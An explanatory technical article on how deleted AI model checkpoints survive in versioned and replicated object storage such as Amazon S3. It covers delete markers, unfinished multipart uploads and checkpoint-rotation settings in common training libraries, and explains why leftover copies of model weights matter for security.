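# How deleted model weights survive in versioned and replicated object storage

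## Checkpoints, object stores and why a leftover copy matters

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts, and together they hold what the model has learned. A checkpoint is a saved state of a model in training. It contains the weights and usually the extra data needed to resume training. Companies that train large models save checkpoints throughout a run, often in an object store, which is a service that stores whole files and returns them in response to web requests. Amazon S3 is the best known, and its main rivals are Google Cloud Storage and Azure Blob Storage. All three offer settings that protect against accidental deletion. With such a setting on, a deleted file can disappear from the ordinary listing while its data stays recoverable, either for a few days or for as long as someone pays for the storage.

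For most data that is welcome. Weights are a harder case, because a copy that everyone has forgotten is still a working model.

### What a checkpoint holds

Developers commonly store each of a model's parameters, or weights, in 16 bits (2 bytes), so the weights of a hypothetical one-trillion-parameter model fill 2 terabytes (TB). A checkpoint containing only the weights is enough to run the model. Resuming training where it stopped requires a full checkpoint, which also contains a higher-precision copy of the weights and the working data of the optimizer, the algorithm that calculates how much to change each weight.

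Training software keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, at 4 bytes per parameter, because a training step changes most weights by very little, and 16-bit numbers are too coarse to record the change. In the common bfloat16 format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 rounds back to 1. The software applies its updates to the 32-bit copy and derives the 16-bit weights from it.

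The optimizer's data is larger still. Adam, a very common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every parameter. Write g for the gradient, which measures how the model's error changes as that one weight changes. At each step Adam computes

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g  and  v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

where β₁ and β₂ are constants a little below 1. It then moves the weight by an amount roughly proportional to m/√v. Both averages build up over many steps, so a run that restarts without them has to build them again and may become unstable while it does. Each takes 4 bytes.

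| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Size at one trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 2 TB |
| Copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 4 TB |
| Two optimizer averages, 32-bit | 8 | 8 TB |
| Full checkpoint | 14 | 14 TB |

In a storage-blog post on checkpointing, AWS (Amazon Web Services, the cloud business that runs S3) gives a different count of 10 bytes per parameter, with 2 for the weights, 8 for the optimizer and no 32-bit copy of the weights. A model of 100 billion parameters would then have a 1 TB checkpoint, and the hypothetical model would have a 10 TB one. The right figure depends on the training software. Across these counts, a full checkpoint is five to seven times the size of the weights, and anyone who holds it can discard the optimizer data and keep the model.

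A checkpoint is rarely a single file. Large models don't fit on one GPU, so each GPU holds, and typically saves, its own slice. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (Gossman, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSpeed, a popular training library, produces hundreds to thousands of files per checkpoint this way. TorchSnapshot, which the paper benchmarked, splits large pieces into 512 MB chunks by default and writes each chunk to its own file. At that setting, the 14 TB checkpoint would take up roughly 27,000 files. Deleting a checkpoint then means deleting thousands of files, and a cleanup job that fails partway through leaves the rest behind.

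### Buckets, keys and requests

An object store keeps each file as an object inside a container called a bucket. A bucket belongs to a customer's account, and many of the settings that decide what happens to deleted data apply to the bucket as a whole. Within it, every object has a key, which is simply its full name, for example `run7/step120000/shard0042`. Four kinds of request do most of the work:

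- **Put** uploads an object under a key.
- **Get** returns the object stored under a key.
- **List** returns the keys in a bucket, with sizes and dates, and can restrict the answer to keys that begin with a given prefix.
- **Delete** names a key and asks the store to remove the object.

This looks like a disk's file system but differs in ways that matter for deletion. An ordinary bucket has no real folders. The slashes in the key above are just characters, and a web console shows folders only for convenience. To delete a folder, a tool has to list every key with that prefix and request the deletion of each. Objects also can't be edited in place. To change one byte, a program uploads the whole object again under the same key. To rename an object, it usually copies the object to a new key and deletes the old one. Routine housekeeping therefore causes many overwrites and deletes, each of which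 can leave data behind.

The larger difference is who controls the hardware. When someone deletes a file on a local disk, the operating system removes the name and marks the space as free. The data may remain until something overwrites it, but the owner can wipe or physically destroy the drive. A customer of an object store has no physical access to the drives and doesn't know which ones hold the data. The customer can only send requests and change settings, and the effect of a delete request depends on those settings. In a bucket with versioning on, for example, a delete that names only the key adds a delete marker and leaves the earlier data in place.

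Reading a file on a disk inside a training machine requires getting into that machine, whereas reading an object requires credentials with the right permission and a network path to the store. That path may start anywhere on the internet unless the customer has restricted it.

### Where object storage sits in a training cluster

Most of the checkpoints in a large run never reach a bucket. Gossman and colleagues describe the usual path, in which data moves from GPU memory to the host machine's main memory, then to a local disk, and finally to a shared external system. In scientific computing, that system is normally a parallel file system such as Lustre, which spreads files over many servers so that thousands of processes can read and write at once. In the cloud, it may be Lustre, an object store or both. AWS describes customers who combine S3 with its managed Lustre service, using each for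 different parts of the work.

Saving checkpoints often limits the work lost when machines fail, but each save takes time. AWS gives the example of a cluster of 500 machines, each with a 0.1 percent chance of failing on any given day. One machine would fail about once every 1,000 days, but the cluster would have a failure every two days. If all 4,000 accelerators in the cluster stop for three minutes for each save, each pause wastes 200 GPU-hours. Saving every half hour would waste 9,600 GPU-hours a day.

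Software that copies the data aside and uploads it in the background removes much of the pause. The other remedy is to save to several storage tiers at different rates. An AWS post outlines a schedule that saves a checkpoint to fast local storage every 5 minutes, to a middle tier every 30 minutes, and to durable storage such as S3 every few hours. If "every few hours" means every three, a day produces 288 local checkpoints, 48 in the middle tier and 8 in durable storage. The post's sample code saves to durable storage hourly, which would produce 24 there.

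The local checkpoints are short-lived by design, since each sits on one machine and doesn't survive its termination. The sample code also copies them to a neighboring machine, so even this tier can hold more copies than expected. Developers send checkpoints to the S3 bucket so that they outlast the cluster, and AWS advertises 99.999999999 percent durability for S3. The bucket gets a small share of what a run writes, but the checkpoints there are the most likely to still exist a year later.

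### Why every copy counts

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights avoids the cost of training it, which is far higher than the cost of running it. In its report on protecting model weights, the American research organization RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). To use the stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which RAND thinks an attacker might infer from the structure of the weights. The thief can also run the model without the developer's monitoring or usage limits.

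The weights are therefore only as secure as their worst-protected copy. RAND points out that even if a system is otherwise comprehensively secured, an attacker can steal any less secure copies of the weights that exist. A developer can either guard each forgotten copy as well as the main one or destroy it, but must know the copy exists to do either. How much a thief gains from an old or half-trained checkpoint varies a good deal. Once a developer publishes the weights, protecting any particular copy achieves nothing.

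No published incident so far shows a frontier laboratory losing weights through an old object version. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. In both cases, the developer had given the files to outsiders before they leaked.

### Official guidance on inventories and deletion

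RAND's 2024 report sets out five security levels. The second, which targets opportunistic professional attackers, requires organizations to keep track of all copies of their model weights. According to the report, untracked copies are likely to turn up inside an organization, for example because a researcher copied the weights to another server to work with them. The report calls for the organization either to block such copies technically or to search its network for them regularly. It also calls for gathering all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems, as a precondition for many other controls.

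The European Union has a voluntary rule that comes close to requiring a full inventory. Developers who sign the safety and security chapter of its code for general-purpose AI, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), agree to account for all copies of unreleased model parameters, on all devices and in all locations, through a secure internal registry. The duty lasts until the developer releases the parameters for public download or securely deletes them, and it exempts models less capable than one already open to download. On a plain reading, the duty still applies to a deleted checkpoint that an administrator can restore. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI signed only this chapter.

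RAND's newer *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), which matches security controls to a user's answers about a system, is looser on this point. The RAND controls for model weights include a centralized inventory, but the wording covers "production ML models". A checkpoint from the middle of a training run is not in production, so a developer could comply with that wording and still leave thousands of old checkpoints unrecorded. Of the nineteen controls in the same table as the inventory, one recommends regular backups of the weights and none deals with deleting them.

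The strongest official wording on deletion is in *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners. A short item headed "Plan secure delete capabilities" calls for automatic, irreversible deletion, "without any retention or remnants", once a process that exposed models or data has finished. Its examples of what to delete are cryptographic keys and the models used in training and validation. Seven agencies from five countries collaborated on the document, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA's announcement, *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024).

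Taken literally, that standard rules out every hidden copy in an object store, but there are two reasons not to rely on it too heavily. First, the NSA's press release (2024) addressed the guidance to owners of national security systems and to defense contractors that run AI systems built by somebody else, so a laboratory training its own model falls outside it. Second, the standard is a single bullet point that doesn't specify a method, and it comes directly after a recommendation to use immutable backup storage, where nobody can alter the contents. The agencies also recommend archiving encrypted copies of each model release, keeping models and parameters under version control, and being ready to roll back to an earlier state. These measures are sensible protection against sabotage and accidents, but they multiply the copies that someone must later delete without remnants, and the agencies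 don't explain how to reconcile them with the deletion standard. An organization that wants to follow both has to decide in advance which copies to keep and for how long.

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) also has a principle on disposal. According to TechRepublic's *UK Announces 'World-First' Cyber Code of Practice*, developers and operators should securely dispose of training data or a model after transferring or sharing ownership of it. This condition is narrower than the NSA's and wouldn't cover an old checkpoint whose ownership is never transferred or shared.

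A checkpoint file that someone has deleted from a bucket can survive in any of these places:

- a noncurrent version in the same bucket
- a replica in another bucket, region or account
- the provider's soft-delete store
- a separate backup
- a copy on a local disk or parallel file system

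## What a delete request does in a versioned bucket

A checkpoint can remain in its bucket after someone deletes it. In Amazon S3, this depends mainly on versioning, the bucket setting that makes S3 keep earlier data when someone overwrites or deletes an object.

### The three states of a bucket

Every bucket starts unversioned. An administrator can enable versioning and later suspend it, but can never return the bucket to its unversioned state, according to AWS's *Retaining multiple versions of objects with S3 Versioning*. The setting applies to every object in the bucket, so a team that wants its checkpoints unversioned has to keep them in a different bucket.

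Delete requests come in two forms. A simple delete names only the object's key. A permanent delete also names a version ID, the identifier that picks out one version of the object. What each does depends on the state of the bucket:

| Bucket state | Overwrite | Simple delete | Permanent delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never versioned | Replaces the data | Removes the data | Not needed, since a simple delete already removes the data |
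| Versioning enabled | Adds a new version and keeps the old one | Adds a delete marker and removes nothing | Removes the named version |
| Versioning suspended | Replaces the "null" version if there is one and keeps all others | Removes the "null" version if there is one, adds a delete marker and keeps all others | Removes the named version |

With versioning enabled, every upload to a key creates a version with its own ID. An ordinary get request returns the newest, called the current version, and any older ones are called noncurrent versions. Each version is a complete copy of the object, and AWS charges the normal storage rate for it. Two 2 TB checkpoints saved one training step apart take up 4 TB, even if they are nearly identical.

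A simple delete in a versioned bucket puts a delete marker on top of the object's existing versions. This empty placeholder becomes the current version and makes the object look deleted. Only a permanent delete removes data, and AWS's technical reference for the request, *DeleteObject*, specifies that it needs a separate permission. A training job with permission only for simple deletes can hide its old checkpoints but can't remove them.

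Some routine operations create unintended versions. According to AWS's *How S3 Versioning works*, copying an object counts as an upload, but changing its tags doesn't. Renaming a 2 TB file involves a copy followed by a simple delete, so it leaves 4 TB in the bucket. If several machines write to the same key at once, perhaps because a job is misconfigured, S3 keeps every write.

### The null version, and why suspending versioning removes nothing

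Objects uploaded before anyone enabled versioning have the version ID "null". Enabling versioning doesn't change them. The next upload to the same key gets a real ID and becomes the current version, and the null version is kept as a noncurrent version. While versioning is enabled, a simple delete hides a null version without removing it. One sentence in AWS's *Troubleshooting versioning* suggests otherwise, but it contradicts both an earlier statement on the same page and the reference for the delete request. That sentence was probably meant for buckets with versioning suspended.

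Suspending versioning changes only how S3 handles future requests, so existing versions with their own IDs stay in place. S3 treats new uploads almost as if versioning were off. It gives each one the ID "null", and a key can have only one null version, so each upload replaces the last null version. AWS's *Adding objects to versioning-suspended buckets* shows an example in which a null version becomes current while an older version, 111111, remains. If suspension also erased earlier versions, a single settings change could destroy every backup in the bucket.

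In a bucket with versioning suspended, a simple delete removes the null version and puts a delete marker in its place. If the key has no null version, the request only adds the marker, as AWS's *Deleting objects from versioning-suspended buckets* describes.

Suppose a job saves a 2 TB checkpoint with versioning enabled. An administrator then suspends versioning, and the job saves to the same key twice more before deleting the checkpoint. The second save becomes the null version, the third replaces it, and the delete removes it. The first save survives because it has a non-null version ID, so 2 TB of the oldest weights remain in the bucket, even though its owner may believe that versioning is off.

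When an object is uploaded before versioning is enabled, it becomes the null version and the oldest version of its key. If an administrator later suspends versioning and a user sends a delete request without a version ID, S3 removes that oldest version and keeps the newer ones behind a delete marker.

When S3 deletes an object with a null ID in a suspended bucket, it permanently removes the null version, but earlier versions with real IDs may well exist, as version 111111 does in the illustration. AWS's *Deleting a single object* includes a misleading note that says the object is permanently deleted because no previous versions exist.

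### What the user sees after a simple delete

S3 answers a successful delete request with the status code 204 whether the request removed data or only added a marker, so a script that checks only the status code can't detect which happened. The response's headers, which are lines of extra information sent with it, show the difference. After a simple delete in a versioned bucket, they include the version ID of the new marker.

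Anyone who then requests the object by its key gets a 404 (Not Found) error, just as for an object that never existed. The response also includes the header `x-amz-delete-marker: true`. According to AWS's *Working with delete markers*, S3 omits this header when no marker is involved and never sends it with the value "false". A 404 with the header therefore means that the object's current version is a delete marker and that older versions containing data may still exist. Many users won't see the header. In AWS's example, the command-line tool reports only a 404 error and that the object was not found.

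The marker has a version ID too, and a request for that ID returns a different error, 405 (Method Not Allowed). The response includes the time S3 created the marker, which can help an investigator work out when someone deleted a checkpoint.

An ordinary listing leaves out a deleted object. A version listing, which is a separate request with its own permission, returns every version of every key and all the delete markers, up to 1,000 entries at a time. A 14 TB checkpoint split into 27,000 files would, after a simple delete of each file, have 27,000 versions and 27,000 markers, and listing them all would take at least 54 requests.

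Delete markers take up almost no space. AWS counts a marker's size as the length of its key name, so the marker for `run7/step120000/shard0042` is 25 bytes. At that length, 27,000 markers would total less than 1 MB, while the data they hide would still take up 14 TB.

A reader with the right permission can still retrieve a deleted object with a get request that names the version ID. The request returns that version in full and leaves the delete marker in place, so someone could download an old checkpoint without changing how the bucket looks to anyone else.

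### A worked example: three saves and a delete

Suppose a training job saves its weights to the key `latest` three times in a bucket with versioning enabled. Each file is 2 TB, the size of the hypothetical one-trillion-parameter model's weights, and S3 can store it as a single object. Even the full 14 TB checkpoint would now fit in one object, because AWS's *Amazon S3 increases the maximum object size to 50 TB* (2025) announced a limit ten times the old one. After the third save, a cleanup script sends a simple delete. In the table, A, B and C are the version IDs of the three saves, and D is the version ID of the delete marker.

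| Step | Request | Current version | Noncurrent versions | Data stored and billed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Save `latest` | A | none | 2 TB |
| 2 | Save `latest` again | B | A | 4 TB |
| 3 | Save `latest` again | C | B, A | 6 TB |
| 4 | Simple delete of `latest` | D (marker) | C, B, A | 6 TB, plus 6 bytes for the marker |

An ordinary listing shows 2 TB after each of the first three steps and nothing after the fourth. In an unversioned bucket, the listing would match the amount actually stored. This versioned bucket still holds 6 TB after the fourth step, and the delete has slightly increased the bill.

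There are several ways to go on from step 4:

- **Remove the marker.** A permanent delete that names D takes away the marker. C becomes current again, and `latest` reappears in the listing. The bucket still holds 6 TB.
- **Remove one version.** A permanent delete that names B removes B's data for good and leaves 4 TB. The marker is still on top, so `latest` still looks deleted, and both A and C remain recoverable.
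- **Send another simple delete.** S3 adds a second marker, as AWS's *Managing delete markers* explains, and all 6 TB remain. Anyone who wants `latest` back must now remove both markers.
- **Remove everything.** This takes a permanent delete for each of A, B and C, and a fourth for D to clear the marker.

If someone removes the delete marker first, C becomes the current version again. Permanently deleting C then makes B current, and the next person to request `latest` receives older weights under the same name. A user who checks whether `latest` still exists will find that it does and may conclude that the delete failed.

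AWS recommends two ways to check whether an object has been permanently deleted: searching the bucket with the console's version view switched on, or generating an inventory report of the bucket. If neither shows the object or a delete marker for it, the deletion is permanent. These checks cover only that bucket, so a replica could still exist elsewhere.

### Why common tools mislead

Most people don't write requests by hand. They use a command-line tool or a web console, and several common commands never touch old versions.

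The usual way to delete a folder of checkpoints is `aws s3 rm --recursive`, which has no option for naming a version. AWS's *Emptying a general purpose bucket* states that in a bucket with versioning enabled, this command only adds delete markers. The command prints a line beginning with "delete:" for each key, so a user who runs it on a checkpoint of 27,000 files sees 27,000 such lines. In AWS documentation, this output looks the same whether or not the data has been removed.

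Trying to delete the bucket itself gives a clearer warning that data remains. The command `aws s3 rb --force` deletes the objects in a bucket and then tries to delete the bucket, but it doesn't delete object versions. S3 doesn't allow a bucket that still contains versions to be deleted, so the command fails, as AWS notes. An administrator who only deletes objects to free up space doesn't see this error.

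In the web console, the default view lists only current versions, so an object with a delete marker on top disappears from it until the user turns on "Show versions". The user has to type "delete" to confirm an ordinary deletion in a versioned bucket, and "permanently delete" to remove a specific version. This wording is a reliable sign of whether the data will survive, though few people would guess that.

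Even with versions showing in the console, a user needs the command line or the object's web address to reach anything older than its 300 most recent versions, according to AWS. A job that overwrites `latest` every hour reaches that limit in 12.5 days.

The console's "Empty" button deletes all versions of all objects in the bucket, including those from before versioning was suspended. `rm --recursive` can leave deleted files recoverable, so someone used to the command line may wrongly expect to recover files after using "Empty".

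Code that deletes object versions can also delete too much. A function in the Python example in AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket* permanently deletes all versions of an object, but it selects them by prefix. Called with the key `run7/step1200`, it would also delete every version of `run7/step12000` and `run7/step120000/shard0042`, because those keys begin with the same characters. A team that adapts the example for checkpoints should add a check that the key matches exactly.

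CoreWeave, an AI cloud provider whose object store accepts S3-style requests, documents how versioning works with rclone, a popular program for moving files between stores. Rclone needs one flag to list old versions and another to list delete markers, which it displays as zero-byte files. A user might mistake a marker for an empty or damaged upload and not realize that terabytes of old versions are still stored. Rclone's `cleanup-hidden` command permanently removes old versions and markers but leaves current objects alone. CoreWeave calls a simple delete a "soft delete", a term that other providers use for a separate setting.

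CoreWeave's instructions for emptying a bucket use standard tools in three steps. The user first runs `rm --recursive`, then lists every remaining version and delete marker and deletes each by its version ID. The third step deals with data that neither kind of listing shows.

### Unfinished uploads

Software normally sends a large file to S3 in parts, using multipart upload. The software first asks S3 to start an upload and receives an upload ID. It then sends the parts, in any order and often many at once. Finally, it asks S3 to complete the upload, and S3 joins the parts into one object. If one part fails, the software can resend that part alone.

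A file may have up to 10,000 parts of at most 5 GiB (about 5.4 GB) each, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 multipart upload limits*. The 2 TB file in the example would need at least 373 parts. AWS suggests considering multipart upload for files of 100 MB or more, so even a checkpoint saved in 512 MB chunks would normally be uploaded this way.

Until a multipart upload is completed, there is no object or version, only a set of parts attached to an upload ID. S3 can't distinguish a crashed sender from a slow one. By default, it sets no time limit and keeps the parts until someone completes or aborts the upload. AWS's *Uploading and copying objects using multipart upload in Amazon S3* explains that the owner pays for the parts throughout. S3 can abort old uploads automatically, but only if someone sets up a lifecycle rule.

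Training runs can leave incomplete uploads behind because machines fail in the middle of saves. The high-level `aws s3` commands usually clean up after a timeout or a manual cancellation, but a machine that has crashed can't send the abort request. AWS notes that these commands also can't resume a failed upload, so a retry starts again from the first part under a new upload ID. If a machine crashes after sending 1.5 TB of a 2 TB checkpoint and its replacement uploads the whole file, the listing shows one 2 TB object, but the bucket holds 3.5 TB.

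Unfinished uploads don't appear in ordinary listings or in version listings, because they aren't versions. To see them, a user has to list the uploads in progress. They remain even after a user permanently deletes every version of the object with the same name. In CoreWeave's store, they also block deletion of the bucket, and the company says they are the most common reason a bucket that looks empty can't be deleted.

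It is less clear how much a thief could get from the parts than from an old version. Someone with sufficient permissions could list the parts and complete the upload with whatever had arrived, although AWS describes the parts as unusable and an ordinary get request can't return them. The result would probably be a truncated file. In the crash example, it wouldn't be a working model, but it would contain three quarters of the weights.

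When two multipart uploads to the same key overlap in a versioned bucket, the one that started later becomes the current version, regardless of which finishes first. AWS gives the example of uploads started at 10:00 and 11:00. If the 10:00 upload finishes last, its data immediately becomes a hidden, noncurrent version, even though nobody overwrote or deleted it.

Aborting an upload removes its parts, but parts still in transit when the abort request arrives may finish uploading and stay in storage. AWS therefore advises waiting until all transfers have stopped before aborting.

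## How "keep the last few checkpoints" becomes "keep them all"

Training software automatically saves a new checkpoint every few minutes or hours and deletes an old one, so that only the last few remain. This process, called checkpoint rotation, is meant to keep storage use roughly constant during a run. In a versioned bucket, however, the software normally issues simple deletes, which add delete markers and free no space. A job set to keep three checkpoints can therefore leave hundreds in the bucket.

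### How training software rotates checkpoints

A single setting usually controls which checkpoints are kept. PyTorch's documentation for TorchRL, its reinforcement-learning library, describes a `CheckpointRotation` class in which `keep_last` sets how many of the newest checkpoints to keep. An optional `keep_best` also keeps the one that scores best on a chosen measure. TorchTitan, a PyTorch library for training large models, has a similar setting, `keep_latest_k`. AMD's *Checkpoint management*, a guide to the chipmaker's own training software, lists a default of 10 for `keep_latest_k` and recommends using it to limit disk use.

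PyTorch's own tool for distributed checkpoints doesn't rotate anything. It leaves that to whichever training framework calls it, as Gaffney, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Orbax*, point out, so PyTorch users get different behavior from different frameworks. Orbax is Google's checkpointing library for JAX, the main alternative to PyTorch for large-scale training, and it includes rotation. According to Orbax's *CheckpointManager*, a `preservation_policy` now decides which checkpoints survive, replacing an older `max_to_keep` number. With neither set, Orbax keeps everything. It can also keep the best checkpoints instead of the newest, but by default it never deletes one that has no score, so a job that stops recording scores also stops deleting. (`CheckpointManager` belongs to Orbax's older interface. The developers have written a successor, but Orbax didn't expect to make it the default before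 late 2026.)

Some frameworks automatically delete only some of the checkpoints they save. OLMo-core, the Allen Institute for AI's training library, saves permanent checkpoints every 250 steps by default and can also save "ephemeral" ones at shorter intervals. Under the default settings, it removes only the ephemeral ones (*Source code for olmo_core.train.callbacks.checkpointer*).

A job may also save the model in more than one way. In April 2026, Marin, an open project for training language models, changed its defaults to keep only the final checkpoint and a temporary one for restarts. *Make default checkpoint retention conservative* (Held, 2026) proposed the change. An automated code review of the proposal found that fine-tuning jobs also exported the model in a second format every 500 steps, and that the new setting didn't apply to those exports.

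### The request behind each setting

Lightning, a popular framework built on PyTorch, is a clear example because AWS publishes the code that deletes its checkpoints. The callback in Lightning AI's *Source code for lightning.pytorch.callbacks.model_checkpoint* saves checkpoints while monitoring a quantity such as the model's error, and its `save_top_k` setting determines how many to keep. To remove a checkpoint, the callback calls a storage plugin. AWS's *Amazon S3 Connector for PyTorch now supports writing checkpoints with PyTorch Lightning* (2024) announced a plugin that lets training jobs save, load and delete checkpoints directly in an S3 bucket.

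The plugin's removal function, shown in AWS's *Source code for s3torchconnector.lightning.s3_lightning_checkpoint*, checks the checkpoint's address, splits it into a bucket and a key, and calls `delete_object(bucket, key)`. The call includes no version ID, so in a versioned bucket it is a simple delete, according to AWS's *Object / Action / delete*. The function raises no error, and training continues. To delete a checkpoint permanently, the plugin would have to record the version ID of every save and include it in the delete call, and the job would need the extra permission.

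OLMo-core logs "Removing old checkpoint at" and the path, deletes the checkpoint's metadata file, and then clears the directory. If the directory is in a bucket, one process does this for the whole job, and the code specifies a path but no version ID. The log line appears before the first deletion, so it shows at most that the job tried to delete the checkpoint. In a versioned bucket, deleting without a version ID leaves the old weights stored, so these logs can't be used to show that the weights are gone.

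NVIDIA's reinforcement-learning library NeMo RL has a `keep_top_k` setting, and *Source code for nemo_rl.utils.checkpoint* uses `shutil.rmtree`, Python's ordinary command for deleting a folder on a file system. Some teams use adapter software that makes a bucket look like a folder. The adapter must turn each file deletion into a request to the store, but the deletion has no version ID to pass on.

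Composer, a PyTorch library from MosaicML, sends the object store no request when it rotates checkpoints. MosaicML's *CheckpointSaver* explains that `num_checkpoints_to_keep` controls only the number of copies on local disk and that Composer doesn't delete checkpoints from remote file systems. Setting that number to 0 removes each local copy once its upload finishes, but the bucket still keeps every checkpoint from the run. These checkpoints appear in an ordinary listing and accumulate whether or not versioning is on.

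Other jobs rotate checkpoints by overwriting them. A tutorial from MinIO, which makes S3-compatible storage software, saves a small model under the same name after each of ten passes through the training data, in a bucket with versioning on. The overwriting is intentional, so that the version stands in for the pass number. An ordinary listing would show one file, although the bucket holds ten versions. The same code would produce the same history for someone who didn't know versioning was on.

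Experiment trackers, which record training runs and often store the resulting models, can delay deletion further. When a user deletes a run or a file in the Weights & Biases tracker, the software updates its own records first and cleans up the bucket later in the background, sometimes with a lag. Customers who host the tracker themselves have to turn on this cleanup for artifacts, the tracker's name for stored files such as datasets and models. Otherwise, a model can disappear from the tracker while its files stay in the bucket.

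### Moving a checkpoint instead of deleting it

Deleting a large checkpoint's thousands of files takes time, so Orbax offers two options that move the checkpoint out of the way instead.

The first, `todelete_subdir`, renames the old checkpoint into a subdirectory that the user names. On a local disk this is almost instant for a checkpoint of any size, since only the name changes. Orbax ignores the option for Google Cloud Storage and deletes the files directly.

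The second, `todelete_full_path`, is the Google Cloud counterpart. In the documentation's example, a run saves to `gs://my-bucket/experiments/run1/` and the user sets the option to `trash/`. Orbax then moves each old step to `gs://my-bucket/trash/<step identifier>` "for future cleanup". The documentation calls this "soft-deleting", but it is unrelated to the soft-delete settings that storage providers offer.

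Neither option includes the cleanup, so someone has to write a script or a lifecycle rule for it, and it is easy to assume that someone already has. MaxText, Google's JAX software for training language models, offers both options but leaves them off by default. MaxText's *GCS bucket-based checkpointing* describes them as places to move checkpoints to "before deletion", which a reader could take to mean that deletion follows automatically.

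If nobody runs the cleanup, rotation only moves older checkpoints to another folder. The run's folder holds the last three, as configured, and `trash/` holds all the others as complete, current objects. A developer who checks only the run's folder won't see them, though they appear in a listing of the whole bucket. The path in Orbax's example also omits the run's name, so an administrator who finds `trash/120000` a year later can't tell from the path which model it contains, and may well leave it alone for fear of deleting something important.

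Versioning makes this worse, because a move is normally a copy followed by a delete. In a versioned bucket, a 14 TB checkpoint takes up 28 TB after the move, with one copy visible in `trash/` and another hidden in the run's folder. A later cleanup that uses simple deletes hides the copy in `trash/` too and frees nothing. Google offers buckets with real folders, where a rename doesn't copy the data.

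### Deletions that never finish

By default, Orbax deletes old checkpoints at the end of each save. With `enable_background_delete` on, a separate thread deletes them while training continues. According to the documentation, these deletions might not finish unless the program closes the checkpoint manager properly before it exits.

If a program exits while deleting a checkpoint, much of the checkpoint can remain. MaxText sets Orbax's target file size to about 2 GB, so a 14 TB checkpoint would have around 6,500 files. At a hypothetical 50 deletions a second, removing them all would take a little over two minutes. A program that exits after one minute would leave roughly 3,500 files, or 7.5 TB. If the bucket has versioning on, someone with the right permissions can also recover the 3,000 deleted files and reassemble the entire checkpoint.

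A crash during a save can also leave a partial checkpoint behind. As Gaffney and colleagues explain, Orbax writes a new checkpoint to a temporary location and marks it as complete only when every process has finished. If the save is interrupted, the partial checkpoint stays in that location. Orbax's `cleanup_tmp_directories` option can clear these files when the job restarts, but it is off by default.

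OLMo-core waits until a newer checkpoint is safely written before it removes an older one, which protects the run but means that some removals are always pending. When training ends, the code saves a final checkpoint and doesn't return to the list of pending removals. The next run to use the same folder looks for ephemeral checkpoints from earlier runs and schedules them for deletion, but it can miss some:

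- It skips any checkpoint from a later step than the one it resumes from, so a team that goes back to an earlier point in training keeps the abandoned branch.
- Under the default settings, it removes only steps that are multiples of the current ephemeral interval. If the team has changed the interval, most of the old ones no longer match.
- Because the removal code deletes the metadata file first, an interrupted removal may leave a folder that the next run no longer recognizes as a checkpoint.

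If nobody restarts the run, the search never happens. These leftovers are all current objects that appear in an ordinary listing, so they are easier to find than old versions.

### How fast hidden copies build up

Once a job has saved as many checkpoints as it is set to keep, each new save leads to one deletion. The number of deletions per day then equals the number of saves per day, which gives a simple estimate for a versioned bucket:

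hidden data ≈ saves per day × checkpoint size × days the bucket keeps old versions

If old versions never expire, the last term is the length of the run so far.

Take the 14 TB full checkpoint of the hypothetical one-trillion-parameter model. Suppose that a job saves it to a versioned bucket every two hours for 60 days and keeps the last three. The job makes 12 saves a day and 720 in all. An ordinary listing shows three checkpoints, or 42 TB. The rest depends on whether an administrator has set old versions to expire:

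| Old versions expire after | Visible | Old checkpoints still recoverable on day 60 | Hidden data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 42 TB | 84 | about 1,180 TB |
| 30 days | 42 TB | 360 | 5,040 TB |
| Never | 42 TB | 717 | about 10,000 TB |

With a 7-day expiry window, the hidden data grows by 168 TB a day for the first week, stays level until the run ends, and disappears over the following week. Without expiry, it grows until the run ends and then stays at about 240 times the size of the data the listing shows.

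The formula doesn't include the number of checkpoints to keep, which developers are likely to think of as their storage limit. Raising that number from three to ten would increase the visible data from 42 to 140 TB, but with no expiry the total would be 10,080 TB either way.

These figures are illustrative, and they are too high for many jobs, because jobs that use several storage tiers send only some saves to object storage. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the training machines' memory to hold frequent, compressed records of changes, and sends only an occasional full checkpoint to remote storage such as S3. If the hypothetical job sent one full checkpoint a day to the bucket, 57 of its 60 saves there would be hidden without expiry, taking up 798 TB. If it saved every two hours but sent only the 2 TB of 16-bit weights, the 717 hidden copies would take up about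 1,430 TB, and all of them would still be usable models.

Other jobs save far more often. According to the automated review of Marin's new defaults, a job saves a temporary checkpoint every ten minutes and each one replaces the last, which means 144 deletions a day. Marin's setup guide warns about Google's soft delete, which is separate from versioning, is on by default for new buckets, and keeps deleted objects for at least seven days. By the same formula, seven days of retention leaves 1,008 deleted checkpoints in storage for the one that is visible. Marin describes the resulting growth in storage as an explosion, although its checkpoints are only gigabytes each. The guide tells users to turn soft delete off as soon as they create a bucket and to check every month that it is still off.

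### Measured growth

Few published measurements cover checkpoint storage over a whole run. One of the best comes from *From Detection to Recovery* by the infrastructure company Lablup Inc. (2026), which analyzed 55 days of monitoring data from a 504-GPU cluster training Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model. Use of the cluster's shared storage rose from about 450 TB to 963 TB, which Lablup says was mainly because checkpoint files accumulated.

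The analysis identified 523 saves from bursts of writing to storage. Each save wrote about 1.3 TB, or just under 13 bytes per parameter, close to the 14 bytes in the worked example. For most of the period, saves were about 2 hours and 14 minutes apart, so the example's two-hour interval is also realistic, at least for a job that writes to a fast shared file system.

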